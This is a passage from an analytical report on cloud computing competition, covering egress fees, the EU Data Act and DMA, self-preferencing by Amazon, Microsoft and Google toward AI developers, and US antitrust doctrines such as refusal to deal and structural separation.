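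This argument against a ban is weaker than it first appears. The model assumes that *k* and *s* together are less than τ, since otherwise no user's move could be worth its cost. If sending data costs providers almost nothing, a ban can reduce welfare only when rewriting software is so expensive that hardly anyone should switch anyway. Ofcom's comparison with smaller rivals suggests that the cost of sending data is a small part of the large providers' fees. In most cases, then, a ban and a cap at cost would probably have similar effects.

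Two other results are more worrying for regulators. When the law limits egress fees, providers may gain by making their products less compatible, because they can no longer rely on the fee to keep users. And if providers can fix both periods' prices in a long-term contract, limiting the fee has no effect, since they can lower the later price along with the fee and recover the money by charging more at the start. Biglaiser and colleagues therefore think a ban must be accompanied by interoperability rules. They acknowledge a grant from Microsoft, though their finding that regulation always helps users and costs providers money goes against Microsoft's interests as a provider. Their model leaves out customers who use two clouds at once, so it does not cover AI developers who pay for every transfer between clouds.

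### What the fee waivers cover

Google waived egress fees for departing customers in January 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft followed in March, according to ABI Research's *Decoding Hyperscalers' New Egress Fee Waivers* (2024). The CMA notes in *Appendix N* that they were responding to the EU's coming Data Act. The terms were narrow. Amazon required customers to remove all their data and software within 60 days, and a company that moved only one application did not qualify.

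In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft offered British customers better terms. The table compares these terms with the original waivers and with the Data Act rules that apply from January 2027.

| What the customer does | 2024 waivers | UK terms from March 2026 | EU from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the provider completely | Free, with a deadline of about 60 days | Free for at least 180 days | Free |
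| Moves one service to a rival | Normal fee | Free for at least 180 days | Free |
| Keeps using two clouds together | Normal fee | No more than the provider's cost | No more than the provider's cost |

The change in the last row matters most to an AI developer with data in one cloud and chips in another. If smaller rivals' prices are a rough guide to cost, the $4,500 bill would fall to between $450 and $900.

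Critics doubted that the British terms would last. Simon Hansford of the rival provider Civo warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce, as The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reported. Kip Meek, who had chaired the CMA's inquiry, called the decision sensible and pragmatic. Hansford's concern is reasonable because the CMA cannot fine either company for breaking a promise. But both companies agreed to write the new fee terms into customers' contracts, which customers can enforce themselves.

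*In Defense of Egress Fees* (2026), published that same month by the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the fees distract regulators from harder problems, such as interoperability and the price of software licences. It accepted that the three large providers charge several times as much as others. By October, Hogg and Bulla were arguing that the 2024 waivers had achieved practically nothing and that lawmakers should turn to how large providers bundle their products.

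Part of their evidence supports a different conclusion. They point out that companies usually move slowly and take only some of their data, so the waivers did not fit what customers do. This explains why the waivers failed without showing that the fees are harmless. The British terms are a better test because they cover partial moves and continuous use of two clouds. If hardly anyone switches under those terms either, the argument that other obstacles matter more will be much stronger.

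### Portability by law

Von Thun and Hanley want the law to require interoperability, so that services from different providers work together, and portability, so that customers can take their data and software elsewhere. They argue that governments have to impose both because companies have a natural incentive to resist them. Dominant cloud providers would have to let customers connect to rival clouds and move to them, and dominant AI companies would have to give their customers the same freedom.

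For Europe, von Thun and Hanley propose extending the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, to cloud services and foundation models. Oddly, their chapter on portability does not mention the Data Act, which the EU had adopted in 2023 and which already contained much of what they wanted. The Data Act applies to cloud providers whether or not they are dominant. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the American think tank CSIS, presents the overlap between the two laws as a burden that will slow the construction of data centres in Europe. Whatever the size of that effect, von Thun and Hanley would need to explain what a second set of switching rules would add.

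The Data Act's main rules on switching have applied since September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, with longer periods for difficult cases. Until January 12, 2027, it may charge for switching only what the move costs it, and after that date it may charge nothing. Providers may still charge customers who keep using two clouds together, but only at cost. These fee rules are close to those the Toulouse model supports, except that the model's rules would also let providers recover their costs when a customer leaves.

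The law does not forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a committed-spend agreement can still keep a customer from leaving. Its technical requirements vary by type of service. A provider of raw servers must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results from the new provider. Providers of databases and other finished tools must offer open interfaces, let customers export data in a common format, and follow European standards once these exist. Amazon and Microsoft have said that British customers will benefit from such standards too.

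None of this converts an application from one provider's tools to another's. AI coding agents may help more with that, and the CMA expects them to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat. Until they do, a company leaving DynamoDB can take its records but still has to pay engineers to rewrite and test the software that uses them.

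## Cloud providers that compete with their own customers

A start-up that sells access to its AI model through Amazon's cloud is both Amazon's customer and its competitor, because Amazon has its own models and owns part of Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are in the same position. Von Thun and Hanley call this a conflict of interest and expect it to lead to self-preferencing, in which a platform's owner favors its own products over rival products that depend on the platform.

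A cloud provider that competes with its customers could copy a product it hosts, show its own models first, sell AI and cloud services as one package, give its own engineers the scarce chips, or degrade a rival's service or cut it off. Von Thun and Hanley write that copying and favouritism over chips already happen in the cloud. They describe most of the other tactics as things a provider "could" do, and support them with examples from other markets.

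### Did Amazon copy MongoDB?

The charge of copying rests on one sentence in Hanley's 2020 ProMarket article: MongoDB was popular on AWS, and Amazon quickly copied it.

MongoDB is a database that keeps records as flexible documents instead of rows in a table. The company that developed it released it in 2009 as open-source software, so cloud companies could sell it as a ready-made service without paying for it. In October 2018 the company changed the licence to require anyone who sold MongoDB as a service to publish the code of nearly all the software they used to run that service, which no large cloud provider was likely to do. Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database that runs on Amazon's own code but accepts commands written for an older version of MongoDB. Amazon said customers had found MongoDB hard to run at scale. MongoDB's share price fell by more than 10 percent.

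Amazon imitated MongoDB's behavior without taking its code. "Quickly" is wrong, since MongoDB was almost ten years old by then. The example also doesn't support Hanley's charge that Amazon can "essentially spy" on competitors, because MongoDB's commands were public and its popularity was well known in the industry. Amazon's advantage was its access to customers who already kept their data on AWS and could add DocumentDB to the same bill.

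Hanley wrote that such behaviour destroys existing competition, but MongoDB's revenue rose from about $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion in the year to January 2025. Most of it now comes from Atlas, MongoDB's own managed service, which runs on all three large clouds. MongoDB therefore competes with Amazon while renting Amazon's servers, and in 2022 the two companies agreed to market Atlas together. A smaller company might have done worse. Everyone else was also worse off, because Elastic and Redis, which make other popular data software, later restricted their licences too, to stop cloud providers from reselling their work.

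### What Microsoft charges its rivals' customers

Microsoft's software licences are a much better example of a company using power in one market to gain an advantage in the cloud. Many companies run their internal systems on Windows Server and the SQL Server database. They can run this software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or on a rival's, but Microsoft sets the price of the software either way. Since 2019 it has restricted the use of existing licences on Amazon's and Google's servers, while offering a discount to customers who use them on Azure. Google complained to the European Commission in 2024 that Windows Server could cost five times as much on a rival's cloud as on Azure.

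Suppose renting a server costs $100 a month from any provider, and the Windows licence costs $20 on Azure and $60 elsewhere. An Azure customer pays $120. To match that, Amazon has to charge $60 for its server, even if its data centres are just as efficient. If the customer chooses Amazon anyway, Microsoft still collects the $60 for Windows.

In its July 2025 decision, the CMA concluded that Microsoft has significant market power in several of these products, and that its licensing makes it harder for Amazon and Google to compete for customers who need those products. Microsoft disputed this. The CMA's later investigation of Microsoft's business software could lead to binding rules.

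The finding supports the general argument that a company will use one product to help another. But the companies harmed were Amazon and Google, not small AI developers, and Microsoft's power came from old office and server software. Selling Azure would remove Microsoft's reason to favour it, but so would a rule requiring Microsoft to charge the same price for its software on every cloud.

### Who gets the chips first

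Von Thun and Hanley cite, as an example of favouritism over chips, a $100 billion supercomputer that Microsoft was reportedly planning with OpenAI. They presumed that others would not be able to use it on equal terms. OpenAI announced the project's successor, Stargate, in January 2025 with Oracle and SoftBank as its main partners.

Microsoft has since provided better evidence. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent if Microsoft had given it all the graphics processors that had come online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft instead gave its own products, such as Copilot, and its own researchers priority over some of the demand from Azure customers. Hood was explaining a growth figure, and nothing suggests that Microsoft wanted to hurt rival AI developers, but start-ups waiting for processors face the same delay whatever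 the motive.

Bundling is also common, though mostly in office software. Microsoft and Google both added AI assistants to their office subscriptions in early 2025 and raised prices. Bundling makes it harder for independent companies to sell their own assistants to those customers, but it has little to do with who owns the data centres.

### Ranking and cutting off rivals

Amazon's Bedrock service gives AWS customers access to models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others. Von Thun and Hanley warn that little prevents Amazon from favouring its own models there, or those of companies it has invested in. They give no example of Amazon doing this, but they cite Google as a precedent. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its Google Shopping service above rival shopping sites in its search results.

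The comparison is weak because developers don't choose a model the way shoppers choose a household product. Writing about Google in *How Self-Preferencing Can Violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, Hanley (2021) cites an analysis in which fewer than 1 percent of searchers clicked on anything on the second page of results. But a developer about to spend $50,000 a month on a model will usually seek out several by name and test them. Amazon could do more harm through things customers can't easily see, such as how fast each model responds or how soon a new version becomes available.

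The warning about cutting off rivals also relies on an example from another market, web search. In 2023 Microsoft reportedly threatened to stop licensing its Bing search index to other search engines if they used it for their own AI chatbots. In August 2025 it went further and closed the general service through which developers bought Bing results, though some large customers kept access. It pointed the rest to a tool that feeds Bing results to AI agents built on Azure. The closure came after von Thun and Hanley wrote, and it is close to what they feared.

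They also predicted that a company selling both a model and applications might cut off a competing application. In June 2025 Anthropic, which sells a coding tool, sharply reduced direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a competing coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic cited limited computing capacity, and one of its founders also said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't own a large cloud, so the case supports their warning about AI models more than the one about cloud providers. There is no known comparable case of Amazon, Microsoft or Google removing an AI developer from its servers because the developer was a strong competitor.

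### Would sabotage pay?

A cloud provider earns money when customers use a rival's model on its servers, and it risks losing those customers if the model works badly. Suppose Amazon earns $35 a month when a customer uses an independent developer's model on Bedrock, and another $40 from the customer's other cloud services. If the customer used Amazon's own model instead, Amazon would earn $60 rather than $35. If Amazon slowed the independent model down, it would gain $25 a month from each customer who switched to its own model and lose $75 from each one who moved everything to another cloud. The sabotage would be profitable only if more than three customers switched for every one who left.

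Leaving is easier when the same model is available elsewhere. By the end of 2025 all three large providers sold Claude, so a customer who wanted it could leave a provider that degraded it. OpenAI's best models spread more slowly because Microsoft kept the exclusive right to sell developers access to them in the October 2025 agreement. Amazon could then offer only those OpenAI models that had been released for anyone to run. Google kept Gemini off Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so customers who wanted it had to deal with Google. Amazon likewise kept its Nova models to itself.

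Common ownership can also make products cheaper and better. Google designs its chips and models together, so it pays less toward Nvidia's profit margin. ITIF, a think tank that often defends large technology companies, argues that banning self-preferencing without considering its benefits would distort competition, and points out that ordinary shops routinely favor their own products. Hanley replies that a grocer who puts the store brand at eye level doesn't have a monopoly.

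Von Thun and Hanley write that dominant providers already have the ability and the incentive to degrade a rival's access. In the example above, the incentive depends on how many customers would switch to the provider's own model, and so on how good that model is. A provider with a poor model has a strong reason to host good ones, since hardly anyone would switch to its own. As its model improves, more customers would switch, and if they are also locked in, few would leave its cloud. Facebook changed in a similar way, inviting outside developers onto its platform when it needed them, then cutting off Twitter's video app Vine in 2013. That the clouds welcome rival models today is therefore weak evidence about what they will do in five years. Their stakes in other developers do give them a reason for restraint. Amazon would lose money on its investment if it damaged Claude, so a developer without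 such a sponsor is at greater risk.

### What Section 2 requires

American law has no general ban on self-preferencing. Hanley argues that Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolisation, can already reach it. The plaintiff has to prove two things:

- The company has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition.
- It gained or kept that power through improper conduct that harmed competition as a whole, and not through a better product, business skill or luck.

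Hanley's article applies this test to Google Search, which had almost 90 percent of its market. Google demoted rival review sites such as Yelp. Dreamstime, a stock-photo company, fell to the back pages of the results after Google made deals with Shutterstock and Getty Images. Hanley considers both examples sufficient for a violation.

In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Dreamstime's suit. In 2023 Amit Mehta, the judge in the government's search case against Google, rejected a claim by a group of states about Google's treatment of sites like Yelp. He ruled before trial that the states had not shown harm to competition in the markets at issue. Google lost the case in 2024, but over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers.

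A case against a cloud provider would be harder still. Amazon had 37.7 percent of the IaaS market in 2024 and a smaller share of the wider cloud market. In the 1945 decision that Hanley cites for the monopoly threshold, the court thought 90 percent was enough, doubted that 60 percent was, and said 33 percent certainly was not. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60 percent, but courts have generally refused to combine competitors' shares unless the competitors conspired.

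A second problem is that the harm occurs in AI rather than in cloud computing. Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Monopolizing Digital Commerce*, thinks Section 2 is broad enough for most digital cases, but not for harm in secondary or complementary markets. Even if Amazon had a cloud monopoly, a plaintiff who accused it of trying to extend that monopoly into AI would have to show a dangerous probability that it would monopolise AI too, and Amazon is nowhere near that point with its Nova models.

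Von Thun and Hanley mention a more promising law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It does not require market power, so the low market shares would matter less, but only the FTC can bring a case under it.

### Can a cloud provider refuse to serve a rival?

If a cloud provider cut off an AI developer, lawyers would call it a refusal to deal. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a company's right to choose its customers, but only "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". *Illuminating the Anti-Coercion Foundations of Refusals to Deal* (Hanley, 2024) argues that the Court has neglected this limit since 2004 and should restore it. Hanley thinks the law is meant to stop a powerful company from using control of something essential to coerce those who need it.

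The 2004 case is *Trinko*, in which a customer accused Verizon of being slow to connect rival telephone companies to its network. The Court found no duty to help them and warned that wrongly punishing companies would discourage innovation. In a discussion published as The Capitol Forum's *Reviving the Anti-Coercion Foundation of Refusals to Deal* (2024), Hanley said the opinion had "more rhetorical bark than legal bite", because it left two older decisions standing:

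- In *Otter Tail* (1973), a power company illegally refused to carry other producers' electricity to towns that wanted to run their own utilities.
- In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains illegally ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth.

Michael Kades, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, also read *Trinko* narrowly. Two appeals courts have revived cases of this kind, one against Comcast in 2020 and one against Duke Energy in 2024.

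An AI developer cut off by its cloud provider would have a better case than the plaintiff in *Trinko*, because the provider would be ending a profitable relationship that it had entered voluntarily, as in *Aspen*. Hanley notes that such a history helps to prove intent. The developer would still need to prove that the provider had monopoly power. A developer that never got chips would have to rely on *Otter Tail*, which many judges are reluctant to extend.

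Other courts have been less receptive than Hanley's examples suggest. Microsoft withdrew technical access to Windows from a maker of rival office software, and in 2013 an appeals court ruled in Microsoft's favor because it had not sacrificed profits merely to hurt a competitor. In 2021 a judge held that Facebook could legally adopt a general policy of refusing access to competing apps. Withdrawing access from a particular rival might have been illegal, but Facebook had done so too long ago for those cut-offs to support the case. Erik Hovenkamp (2024), in *Platform Exclusion of Competing Sellers*, concludes that American law makes this kind of one-sided exclusion "almost impossible to challenge". His conclusion describes current law better than Hanley's more hopeful reading, though Hanley has a good case that the Supreme Court never went so far.

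### Selling the cloud business

Von Thun and Hanley's boldest remedy is structural separation, which would force the large companies to sell their cloud businesses so that no company owns both the infrastructure and the AI services competing on it. They prefer this to rules of conduct because companies can evade such rules and regulators struggle to monitor them. In 2013, for example, the European Union fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a promise to offer Windows users a choice of browsers.

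The effect of a breakup would depend on which businesses were separated. If Amazon sold AWS with Bedrock, Nova and the Anthropic shares included, the new company would have the same conflict of interest, so the models and the shares would have to go elsewhere. Separation would be harder for Google, because Gemini runs on chips that Google designs and houses in its own data centres. A separate Gemini business would have to rent those chips, probably under a long contract with Google, and regulators would have to check that the contract did not bring back the favouritism.

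Courts are reluctant to go this far. In the search case, the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, and instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He found that the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints, and he thought AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition. In 2001, an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft, partly because the trial judge had not shown that such a drastic step was justified.

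Part of Mehta's reasoning would help Hanley, because if a provider used its cloud to cripple a rival's model, the cloud would be the means of committing the offence, which Chrome was not. But a plaintiff would first have to win the case, and no American court has found that any of the three providers has a cloud monopoly, so a court-ordered sale is very unlikely in the next few years. Congress could require a sale without proof of an offence.

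Von Thun and Hanley saw signs that Europe was becoming more willing to break companies up, because the Commission had suggested that Google might have to sell part of its advertising business. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in that case in September 2025, it let the company propose its own remedy first.

### Equal treatment for every customer

Common carriage is a legal duty to serve all customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. American law long applied it to railways, telegraphs and telephones. Von Thun and Hanley argue that judges or state legislatures could extend it to cloud providers without waiting for Congress. The duty would cancel deals that give favoured partners better access to chips.

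Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips available. Its own AI team wants 12,000, a partner wants 8,000 and an independent start-up wants 5,000. Today the provider could give all of them to its own team. Under a rule that it fill the same percentage of each request, each would get 40 percent, or 4,800, 3,200 and 2,000 chips. All three would then have a reason to ask for more than they need, so a regulator would have to require deposits or penalties for unused capacity.

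Requiring equal prices would be less useful, because a provider that charges its own AI team the same $3 an hour as everyone else only moves money between its own accounts, while the start-up pays that money to another company. A common carriage rule for AI would have to govern who gets chips and when, which is harder to supervise than prices.

Von Thun and Hanley cite as a test case Ohio's suit to have Google Search declared a common carrier, which a trial court allowed to proceed in 2022. They disclose that the Open Markets Institute filed a brief supporting Ohio. The suit is an awkward test for the cloud because a search engine has to rank some sites above others and so can't treat them all alike, while a company that rents out identical servers at published prices looks much more like a telegraph office. A ruling about search under Ohio law would settle little for AWS, whichever side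 won.

### The Digital Markets Act

Europe is closest to acting. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes rules on companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and the Commission does not have to prove an abuse first. Von Thun and Hanley urged the Commission in 2024 to designate the dominant clouds. The Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure in November 2025.

In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers even though they miss the law's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The article's headline makes this sound final. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to decide in November, but in early December the designation was still to come, according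 to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. Google Cloud, the smallest of the three providers, is not part of these investigations, though Google has the strongest in-house AI models of the three.

Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* describes unbundling and mandatory interoperability as rules that designation would allow. The DMA's existing text is less helpful for AI than this suggests:

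- **Copying:** a gatekeeper may not use its business customers' non-public data to compete against them. This applies to clouds and is the rule that best fits Hanley's worry about spying, although it would not have stopped DocumentDB.
- **Ranking:** the ban on favouring one's own products covers search engines, app stores and similar services. It would reach Bedrock only if the Commission treated Bedrock as a marketplace.
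- **Bundling:** a gatekeeper may not force customers to take another of the platform services listed in the law. Foundation models are not on the list.
- **Interoperability:** the main rule concerns operating systems and virtual assistants.

None of the obligations on the list covers how scarce chips are allocated. Von Thun and Hanley recognised some of these gaps and asked the Commission to update the obligations. A third Commission investigation, opened alongside the other two, is examining whether the DMA's rules suit the cloud, and could lead to such changes.
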